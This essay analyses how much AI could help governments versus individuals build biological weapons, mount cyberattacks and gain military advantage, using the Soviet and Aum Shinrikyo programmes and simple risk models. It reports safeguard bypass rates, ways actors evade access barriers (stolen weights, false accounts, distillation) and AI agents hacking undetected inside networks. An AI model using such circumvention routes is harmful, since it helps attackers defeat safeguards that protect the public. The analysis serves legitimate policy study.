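# How AI could strengthen governments' offensive power, and why this differs from AI help to individuals

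## What uplift means, and how states and individuals start from different positions

Uplift is how much more someone can do with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. Researchers and AI companies use the word mainly when they ask whether a system such as ChatGPT or Claude could help its user build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into a computer network. They often have in mind a lone individual or a terrorist group. But governments use AI too, and some have run weapons programmes and hacking units for years. A government already has scientists, money and buildings, so the same AI system may give it a different amount and kind of help than it gives an amateur.

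Everything in the definition turns on the comparison. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to a person who owns the textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on how AI affects people's performance, gives the usual meaning as a change in human capability that comes from access to AI. It avoids the word as a main label, partly because "uplift" implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) turns the idea into a ratio:

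U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person alone

A ratio of 1.0 means AI added nothing, and 5.0 means a fivefold gain. A ratio below 1.0 means the person would have done better without it.

The same AI translator can give different people very different uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner can translate one page of Portuguese a day with a dictionary and ten with the AI. A professional can translate ten pages a day unaided and forty with the AI, because checking a draft takes less time than writing one. The beginner gains more as a ratio, 10 against 4, but the professional gains thirty pages a day and the beginner only nine. The professional is also the only one likely to notice if the AI has assigned a tenant's duty to the landlord. A client who needs a 400-page contract translated in two weeks can now hire the professional, who would have needed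 forty days without the AI, but the beginner would still miss the deadline. The ratio is also undefined for a person who could not do the task at all without the AI, because their starting output is zero.

Something similar may be true of laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI's effect on biological risks, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Governments employ many such experts.

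The baseline for measuring uplift also changes as AI spreads. A user who loses access to the best model will normally turn to the next-best tool available, so the best model's uplift for that user is its advantage over that tool. This advantage may be much smaller than the difference between having AI and having none.

### Actors, models and access

A state actor is a government, its armed forces or intelligence services, or a group that works under their direction. A non-state actor is an individual, criminal group or terrorist group that no government directs. Some definitions of uplift already make this distinction. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Chan defines "malicious uplift" as the amplification of harmful capabilities for non-state actors, which excludes governments. Chan worries that small groups without expertise may gain abilities once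 limited to armies and large states. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, measures uplift against an actor's baseline skills, a definition that can apply to governments as well as terrorists. Qi also warns against separating the two kinds of actor too sharply, since models, data, skilled people and open-source tools constantly move between them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese laboratories develop most of the top models, as Chan notes, and the most powerful clusters of AI chips are mainly in those two countries. These chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. Using a frontier model is far easier than building one. For a few hundred dollars, a member of the public can use systems that outperform nearly all human programmers.

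A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Many companies therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so that the company can refuse requests and monitor or close accounts. Refusals, filters and account monitoring are safeguards, a developer's measures against harmful use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that developers were layering safeguards so that the failure of one would matter less, but that sophisticated attackers still got past them about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

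The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and can no longer restrict what people do with them. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the same safety report. The November 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This gap, measured in months, is called a frontier lag, and the term also applies to gaps between countries.

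An actor can shorten a lag through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its ability. This takes a great many outputs but doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights. An access barrier is anything that keeps an actor from using a capable model, such as export controls on chips, checks on who may open an account, or security around the weights.

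### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Two twentieth-century biological weapons programmes, both older than any useful AI, show how widely the starting positions can differ.

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from 1928 until the country dissolved in December 1991. Russia inherited the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued until March 1992. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the US Congress by a historian of the programme. A few months later the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The expanded programme spread over 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. It employed about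 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Spending reached an estimated 100 to 200 million roubles a year at the programme's height, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction.

These figures deserve some caution. Documents from the period remain classified, as Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, and much of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff who were not cleared for the highest decisions. The head count is an estimate, though the scale is not in serious doubt.

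Besides its size, the programme had the advantage of state protection. Many Biopreparat sites also made ordinary pharmaceutical and veterinary products, which hid their military work, and Smithson describes special courts, judges and lawyers inside the Ministry of Justice that handled the programme's legal affairs. In 1979 an accident at a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. Western governments had long been suspicious, but according to NTI their suspicions were confirmed in 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain.

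The Soviet program achieved a lot, but less than the effort might suggest. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, and had reserve factories that could start producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. But its stockpiles still held only older, unmodified strains, even though it had expanded the program to create new ones. Its delivery systems could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska.

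Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. It was large and rich for a group of its kind. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties, and millions of dollars its leaders were willing to spend on unconventional weapons. Peter Bergen, in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, puts followers' donations in the hundreds of millions. The cult also had some scientists. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

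The biological effort ran, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1993. The cult tried several times to attack people but apparently harmed nobody, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people in its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the main study of the cult, explained the difference at the study's launch. He said that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

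Aum also had no one to protect it. In the autumn of 1990 Japanese police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, members dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, which interrupted the group's work. The Soviet programme, by contrast, continued even after dozens of people died at Sverdlovsk.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders, so the facts about the cult are better established than is usual for a terrorist group. But Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, warns against generalising from such an unusual case, and thinks that Aum's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the task. A more careful group might get further. However, Aum's was the most extensive non-state biological programme anyone has uncovered, and a lone individual would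 start from a much lower position.

### Knowledge as one input among several

More than knowledge separated the Soviet Union from Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a study of past state and terrorist programmes, argues that gathering information and expertise was never enough to guarantee success for either. A programme's organisation, management and social setting could all help or hinder it, and secrecy did harm by keeping people from sharing what they knew. The Soviet programme suffered from these problems too. Its managers told new scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, Stalin's purges had killed or imprisoned many of its early researchers, and for decades the state suppressed genetics on ideological grounds.

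Even first-rate specialists needed years to learn how to develop biological weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute whose founding staff included leading virologists. They took about five years to acquire weapons-specific skills, although experienced people from another facility taught them. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. In her judgement, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and only to a limited degree.

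Those virologists were experts in a neighbouring field, the sort of user AI might help move into a new one. Their government could pay them while they practised for five years, and when they finished, it had factories, test sites and an army ready to use what they had learned. If an AI system had cut the five years to two, the state would have saved three years on a programme that was otherwise complete. With the same help, Aum would still have lacked competent management, reliable production and safety from the police.

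Whether AI could have saved those years is disputed. Much of what the virologists lacked was tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards the need for it as a central obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later analysis according to which the obstacle is overstated. If that analysis is right, AI could help a novice more than one would expect from Aum's history, and it could help a state's newly recruited scientists too.

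Even with AI's help, a harmful project needs materials, facilities, trained staff and time. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of surveys and interviews with experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It concludes that AI had so far brought gradual rather than revolutionary change to the spread of such weapons. It also stresses that an actor that becomes more capable does not automatically decide to build or use a weapon. These are expert judgements from September 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since then, but better software does not by itself provide a laboratory or a motive.

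Some governments may have both already. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the US State Department said that year that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. This is one government's assessment of a very closed country. Three Russian military laboratories from the Soviet programme were still shut to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and outsiders had no way to know what went on inside them.

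The history of these programmes is not enough to tell us how much AI adds for a government with institutes and staff, or for a malicious individual with a laptop. Researchers need to measure that separately for each kind of actor and each kind of harm. It is also unclear how much a government would lose without access to the best models, since it could use an open-weight model or one of its own. And it is uncertain whether anyone can deny a determined government access for long, because it can buy chips through intermediaries, steal weights, open accounts under false names or distil models whose weights it cannot copy.

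## The argument that uplift works differently for states

The Soviet state could use newly learned weapons skills in ways that Aum Shinrikyo could not. This is one reason to think that an AI system able to teach such skills would do more harm in a government's hands than in a cult's. That conclusion depends on several claims about what governments have, what they need and how they behave, some much stronger than others. The number of people who might misuse AI counts against the conclusion.

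### Complementary inputs

A weapon takes knowledge, materials and people who can carry out the plan, and a project that lacks any of these will fail. Multiplying the chances of having each one gives a simple model:

chance of success = knowledge × materials × execution

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises anyone's chance of having the necessary knowledge from 0.05 to 0.5. An individual has a 0.1 chance of obtaining the materials and a 0.1 chance of carrying out the plan. For a state, both chances are 0.9.

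| | Materials | Execution | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| State | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.405 | 0.3645 |

AI makes both the state and the individual ten times as likely to succeed, but the state's chance of success rises by 81 times as many percentage points. Even an individual who knows exactly what to do will fail 99 times out of 100, because they lack materials or make mistakes in carrying out the plan. Economists call inputs like knowledge, materials and skill complementary, because each is worth more to someone who already has the others.

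The example assumes that the state starts with no more knowledge than the individual, which is unrealistic for a government with its own weapons scientists. If the state's knowledge started at 0.5 and AI raised it to 0.9, its chance of success would rise from 0.405 to 0.729. That is less than double, though the gain is still 72 times the individual's. If its knowledge started at 0.9, even perfect advice could add only 0.081 to its chance of success. So AI should help a government least in work its scientists already do well, and most where it has laboratories and money but few specialists.

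*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a longer model of the same kind to estimate the danger from individuals and very small groups. It assumes a future AI system that can coach people in laboratory work and in planning an attack. Righetti estimates that this system would raise the share able to synthesise a virus from about 20 to 40 percent among biologists with laboratory doctorates, from 1 to 11 percent among science and engineering graduates, and from 0.1 to 1 percent among other people. The biologists gain the most percentage points, but their share only doubles, while the shares of the other two groups rise at least tenfold. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical system. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference.

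RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) found a different pattern in hacking. It tested people of different skill levels on three complete cyberattacks, with and without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points in a more skilled group, so novices gained more even in absolute terms. But nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment also measured only what people could do at a keyboard, so it is weak evidence about a government hacking unit, which has its own staff and servers and can spend years on a target.

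The worked example also assumes that AI supplies only knowledge. Righetti thinks it could help people obtain materials and avoid the police as well. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed saw the existing obstacles as layers of defence and thought that removing several at once would multiply the risk. If AI also raised the individual's chance of carrying out the plan from 0.1 to 0.5, the individual's overall chance of success would be 0.025, fifty times what it was without AI. The state's chance of carrying out the plan is already 0.9, so AI could add little to it. The state's absolute gain would still be about fifteen times the individual's, compared with 81 times in the original example.

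How far AI can close this gap depends on the weapon. The state's advantage is clearest for nuclear weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that even if expertise were free, enrichment and large-scale manufacturing would still cost money. Hacking depends almost entirely on expertise, so an individual with a good model lacks much less. The essay also treats expertise as the main obstacle to biological weapons, and cites Aum Shinrikyo as a group that had the money but not the understanding. Righetti's figures give this some support. The cult spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, while estimates for the biological weapons programmes of Iraq and South Africa are $80 million and $30 million. Aum was therefore not short of money compared with a small state programme, and AI could perhaps have made up for some of its poor management.

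The number of steps in an attack also affects who is likely to carry it out. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, each of which a more powerful actor is more likely to complete. Their model has a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. If an attack happened, it would still probably come from one of the powerful actors. But as the number of steps falls, the weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

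An example with invented numbers shows why the same AI help can affect individuals and states differently. Suppose that 1,000 individuals and one state attempt the same project, and that at every step each individual has a 0.1 chance of success and the state has a 0.9 chance. If the project takes four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the individuals combined and 0.66 for the state. If it takes three steps, the expected number is 1 for the individuals and 0.73 for the state. An AI system that did one of the four steps for everyone would therefore make the individuals the larger danger, even though it helped both sides.

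Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest step is the main limit on what anyone can do. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for the most damaging biological agents, one step is far harder than all the others, and neither new biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier, so only a well-funded actor intent on harm could complete it. If Montague is right, worries about large numbers of amateurs are misplaced for the very worst attacks, and governments should focus on detecting large secret programmes. The argument is theoretical, meant to fill a gap in the data, and covers only new agents that spread over large areas. Other kinds of attack could also kill many people.

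### Fixed and relative needs

A criminal who wants to break into a dental practice's computers needs a model good enough to do the job, and a better one adds little. A government that wants to read another government's messages has to outdo the people who protect them. Those people are getting better models too, so how good a model the attacking government needs depends on what its opponent has.

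The falling cost of AI affects these needs differently. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p of a model as a function of the money i that its developer invests in computing power for training:

p = f(i)

Better chips and better algorithms raise f over time, so a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. This is called the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which is called the performance effect. The largest investors therefore reach each new ability first. Smaller companies reach it later and individuals later still, but by then the largest investors have usually moved on to something better.

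Someone who needs only a fixed level of capability can wait for the access effect to bring it within reach. Waiting is not enough for a government that competes with richer governments, because the improvements that make its models cheaper also make its rivals' models better. Pilz and colleagues add that where one side can gain only by beating the other, a small lead can bring outsized rewards. Their examples are financial trading, law and entertainment, but much of espionage and war also works this way. Whether such a lead could grow into military dominance is disputed.

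Individuals do not have to wait until they can afford to train a model, since they can download an open-weight one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and finds that it has narrowed over two years. If the best closed model becomes able to carry out some attack in January, and an open-weight model can do so in July, then from July onwards restricting access to the closed model no longer prevents that attack. A government six months behind its rival also has the January ability in July, but its rival has a better model by then, so the government remains at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts.

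Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a team that tests AI for dangerous abilities. In 2026, the team tested several models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. The open-weight models typically performed better than Anthropic's Sonnet models and worse than its more powerful Mythos-class models, but many were still capable enough to cause concern.

The distinction between individuals' fixed needs and governments' relative ones has exceptions. If the dental practice uses a newer model to find and repair its weaknesses, the criminal's old model may no longer be good enough. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers use their advantage this way, by building defences before weaker models catch up. And a government that wants a weapon other countries have had for decades needs a fixed level of help, as a terrorist would. In biology, a better model may not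 protect anyone, because even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. So the claim that months matter to states is most convincing where an opponent can use AI to defend itself, as in hacking, and much less convincing for biological weapons.

A lead can also lose its value when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a post office would gain almost nothing from a better one. If identifying ships in satellite photographs, for example, reached a similar ceiling, a government with an older model could do it about as well as a rival with a newer one. Nobody knows which military and intelligence tasks have such ceilings.

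### Scale

Besides having a better model, a government can run more copies of it than an individual can. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and thousands of agents can work at once if there are enough chips to run them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that running one agent for a day costs $50 and gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw that lets an attacker into some widely used software. An individual with $5,000 can pay for 100 days of an agent's work and will almost certainly find nothing. A government with $50 million can run 10,000 agents for 100 days and expect to find 100 flaws. In practice it would find fewer, since some agents would find the same ones, but it would still have a collection of ways into other countries' computers. These budgets are plausible. Righetti's classification of possible biological attackers gives lone individuals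 between $10,000 and $1 million, and the most capable teams, which would probably have state backing, between $100 million and $10 billion.

Size also helps with tasks that only a government is likely to attempt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a powerful AI system could break into computers all over the world and read and understand the communications on them. An intelligence agency could never hire enough people to read them all. Amodei also argues that autocracies have until now needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Loyal staff are another input that governments are short of. The worked example leaves out what a government would gain by replacing some of its staff with AI, because it assumes that knowledge is the only input AI improves.

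A government needs data centres to run thousands of copies of a model, even if it has stolen the weights. Some undemocratic countries have large data centres, often because foreign companies built them. Amodei notes that these countries' governments could in principle seize the data centres. They could then run a frontier model at scale even though they could not develop one. Amodei considers this a smaller danger than the one posed by a country such as China, which develops its own models.

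Running more AI agents speeds up some work much more than other work. Ten thousand agents can search different parts of a computer program at the same time, but they cannot speed up the growth of a bacterial culture to the same degree. A biological weapons programme using them would soon have more suggestions than its laboratories could test.

Individuals can also rent large numbers of AI agents. Chan worries that terrorists and criminals could direct hundreds or thousands of them at a bank or a utility company, and recent cases suggest that hackers now depend less on having an organisation behind them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company found and stopped on its own service. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report's central claim about hacking is that AI has narrowed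 the gap between well-funded state hackers and people working alone. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and one state spy each attacked multiple victims. Anthropic said this would have taken teams of skilled people a year earlier.

This is evidence against the idea that states gain the most. It fits poorly with the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which judged in 2025 that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. The NCSC expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. The two views may both be partly right. Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse that Anthropic described did not involve its most powerful models, so the cases mainly show what happens when everyone has similar tools. Anthropic also cannot see what a government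 does with a model running in the government's own data centre.

### Numbers and motive

The comparison so far has left out whether each actor wants to attack. Very few people want to kill strangers at random, and Amodei argues that those who do are rarely capable of it on a large scale. Someone able to make and release a dangerous virus probably has a doctorate, is disciplined and has a good career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher suspected of sending anthrax through the post in 2001. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between skill and restraint, because a disturbed person who could never have finished a biology degree might get step-by-step help from a system as capable as a trained virologist.

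Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people might not use the help. An attack that takes months requires patience, the disease might infect the attacker, and violent people often fantasize about guns and soldiers, which a virus would not satisfy. Amodei expects some delay between when an attack becomes possible and when somebody tries it. But some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and it takes only one person with an extremely rare motive to attempt an attack.

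Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus in a given year, compared with only 0.03 in every million science and engineering graduates. On these numbers, the most capable people are also the most likely to try, which seems at first to contradict Amodei. However, people seldom attempt things they have no hope of doing, so the lower rate need not mean that a smaller share of the graduates wish to kill. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the rate among the less skilled, which is close to what Amodei fears.

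There are far fewer governments than individuals, and governments have more to lose. A government that released a contagious disease could infect its own population and would risk retaliation if its victims found out who was responsible. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* compares the chance that a state would deliberately use a catastrophic biological weapon to the chance that it would use a nuclear one. It attributes most of the expected danger to non-state actors, because many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The essay acknowledges that it rests on rough intuition, but its point about the number of potential attackers does not depend on precise figures.

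Accounting for motive reverses the result of the worked example. Suppose that 1,000 individuals each make an attempt. AI adds 0.0045 to each one's chance of success, so it adds 4.5 expected successes. Suppose also that one state has a 1 percent chance of trying. AI adds 0.3645 to its chance of success if it tries, so it adds 0.01 × 0.3645, or about 0.0036, expected successes. The individuals now account for more than a thousand times as much added danger as the state.

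The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1,000 individuals try. If only one did, AI would add 0.0045 expected successes among individuals, barely more than it adds for the state. Serious attempts may well be rare. Righetti estimates that the imagined AI coach would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, if nobody took further precautions. Since Righetti assumes that about a fifth of attacks would turn into epidemics, the 1 percent figure implies roughly one attack every twenty years. The plausible range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is very wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a somewhat lower middle estimate of 0.6 percent. Righetti did not make a matching estimate for states, and says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis.

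Counting successes also treats every success as equally bad. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, express the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity. They think AI is likely to increase both the number of terrorist attempts and the share that succeed, but are less sure that it would make attacks more severe, because the physical obstacles to carrying them out would remain. By their formula, a success by the state in the example would have to be about 1,200 times as harmful as a success by an individual for the two to matter equally. The difference could be that large if the individual poisons a few people and the state starts an epidemic.

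Besides severity, a count of attempts and successes misses what a government can gain from a weapon without using it. Suppose a government finds a way to shut down its neighbour's electricity grid and tells the neighbour during a border dispute. If the neighbour gives up the disputed territory, the government has gained from the weapon, but the count includes no attempt and no success. Individuals can make threats too, but a threat from a government that can plainly carry it out is harder to ignore.

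The 1 percent figure also applies only to peacetime. A government at war, or one that expects to lose power, may take risks it would otherwise avoid. For some kinds of attack, a low figure is unrealistic even in peacetime, because governments spy on each other and break into each other's networks all the time. If the state in the example were certain to try, and attacked 13 separate targets with the same chance of success at each, AI would add about 4.7 expected successes, more than it adds for the 1,000 individuals combined.

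Weapons can also do harm that nobody intended. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80 percent of the catastrophic risk from state biological programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was one such accident, although anthrax, unlike a pandemic virus, does not spread from person to person. If AI led more governments to believe they could build a biological weapon, the danger would grow even if none of them decided to attack.

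Amodei is more worried about powerful actors than about lone killers, and "likely substantially more so". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his first concern, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. This ranking is consistent with his argument about motive because it concerns a different harm. The worst case he describes for individuals is mass death from a biological attack, while for governments it is the seizure of power, at home or over other countries. Releasing a virus would not allow a terrorist to govern anyone, and a government that wants to dominate its neighbours would prefer not to kill them. Much of the disagreement over whether states or individuals are the greater danger arises from which of these harms people have in mind. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

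### Whether a barrier matters and whether it holds

If an AI company turns a government away, the government can build its own model, buy access through an intermediary or steal the weights. Someone working alone can download an open-weight model but can rarely do any of these things. A barrier is therefore less likely to stop a state than an individual, though stopping the state may prevent more harm.

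These considerations pull in opposite directions, and multiplying them shows which is stronger:

benefit of a barrier = chance that it holds × harm that it prevents if it holds

Suppose a barrier has a 0.8 chance of stopping the individual in the worked example and a 0.1 chance of stopping the state. It prevents 0.8 × 0.0045, or 0.0036, expected successes per attempt by the individual, and 0.1 × 0.3645, or about 0.036, per attempt by the state, which is about ten times as many. It would prevent more successes by the individual only if its chance of stopping the state were below about 1 percent. But these figures are for a single attempt by each, so someone who thinks individuals will try often and states hardly ever should still worry more about individuals.

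The example also overstates what the state would lose, because a state without the best model would use the next best. Suppose the best American model would give a Chinese agency a 0.5 chance of having the necessary knowledge, and a Chinese model would give it a 0.45 chance. The barrier would then lower the agency's chance of success only from 0.405 to about 0.365. A state with no good models of its own would lose more, unless an open-weight model worked nearly as well. Amodei notes that most autocracies do not have companies that produce frontier models, and that North Korea has no significant AI industry.

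A barrier that eventually fails may still cause delay, and the value of that delay depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed level of capability or an advantage over a rival. If somebody wants to carry out one particular attack, a six-month delay postpones it by six months. That can still give defenders useful time. Pilz and colleagues describe the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to others as a critical period for preparing defences, during which software companies could repair flaws, for instance. A government in a continuing contest, however, will enter every crisis with an older model than its rival's if the rival can keep renewing the delay.

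A government that lags in AI can catch up overnight by stealing a leading model's weights, so the security of a few companies' weights matters a great deal to this argument. But the stolen copy does not improve on its own. When the developer releases a better model a few months later, the government has to steal again, learn to improve its copy, or accept falling behind. It also needs enough chips to run the model, so restricting its access to them can limit how many copies it runs even after it has the weights. Such restrictions have a mixed record in practice.

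Some people conclude that it makes more sense to focus on non-state actors. Chan calls their misuse of AI one of the most pressing challenges of advanced AI, and proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards so that a terrorist refused by one country's models cannot turn to the other's. Both governments would benefit, since neither wants its power stations or hospitals attacked. They seem much less likely to agree to limit each other's spying. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* similarly argues that measures against poorly funded attackers may be easier to carry out than measures against state weapons programmes, such as checks on whether countries obey the Biological Weapons Convention.

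These are good reasons to act against non-state misuse first, but they don't show that state misuse is less harmful. Governments also can't deal with terrorists entirely apart from their rivalry with each other. Michael O'Hanlon, who replies to Chan in the same Brookings collection, doubts that efforts to deter or detect illicit activity will succeed if the major powers use advanced technologies against one another. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that their warnings assume non-state actors obtain highly capable AI. If barriers slowed its spread, the danger they describe would arrive later or be smaller.

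Restrictions on AI models also have some backup when the threat is an individual. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that where a dangerous step still requires manufactured DNA, specialised equipment or controlled materials, governments can regulate those things even if the restrictions on models leak. At present this backup is weak. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that US federal law does not require such companies to check their orders. If governments tightened these rules, an individual who got past a model's safeguards would still have to deceive a supplier. A state with its own institutes could make much of what it needed without going through a supplier.

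## Theories of how an AI lead could become an offensive military advantage

A government with better AI than its rivals still has to turn that lead into something its armed forces can use. Strategists have proposed four main routes: hacking fast enough to support an invasion, deploying swarms of cheap drones, finding a rival's hidden submarines and missile launchers, and speeding up weapons research. Each route depends on several steps, and AI helps with some far more than others.

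In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military advantage that a lead in AI could bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberweapons and advanced drones to bring at most subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require a way to find a rival's hidden nuclear forces or stop its missiles in flight.

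### Cyberattacks timed to an invasion

Cyberattacks mattered fairly little in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) attributes this partly to preparation time. A sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, even though the malicious code runs in seconds. A government that wants to stop its neighbour's trains on the morning of an invasion has to target the railway's computers long beforehand, break in, and stay hidden until that day. If the railway replaces its software in the meantime, the work is wasted.

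By speeding up hacking, AI could let attackers break into systems closer to the day of an invasion, leaving less time for them to lose access. Suppose an invasion plan needs ten systems to fail at once, and the hackers have a 5 percent chance each month of losing access to each system. If they break in a year ahead, the chance that they still have access to all ten on the day of the invasion is about 0.2 percent. If AI lets them break in only a month ahead, the chance is about 60 percent.

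This requires AI to choose targets, break into them, work out how to damage them and do so on time, with little human help. In September 2025, Withers considered it speculative that an AI hacker could do all of this. The early steps now look much less speculative. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes the company's Mythos Preview model as able to find software flaws and chain them together by itself.

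The weakest step is probably predicting the damage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects: attackers cannot be confident what an operation will do, they must follow complicated secrecy rules, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. But a general who plans to cross a river during an enemy power outage needs to know that the outage will happen. Damage can also extend far beyond the target, as it did in 2017 when Russia's NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukrainian businesses, spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage.

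AI might make the results of some attacks more predictable by adapting to what it finds. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility with no outside network connection, had to follow instructions its makers had written in advance, after years of gathering intelligence on the equipment. Withers thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could operate inside such a network without instructions from outside. It would also be harder to catch, because defenders often discover hackers by noticing their communications.

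### Drone swarms

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very good aircraft. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) suggests that AI could favour large numbers of cheaper ones. An aircraft that flies itself needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

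According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND researchers illustrate this with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

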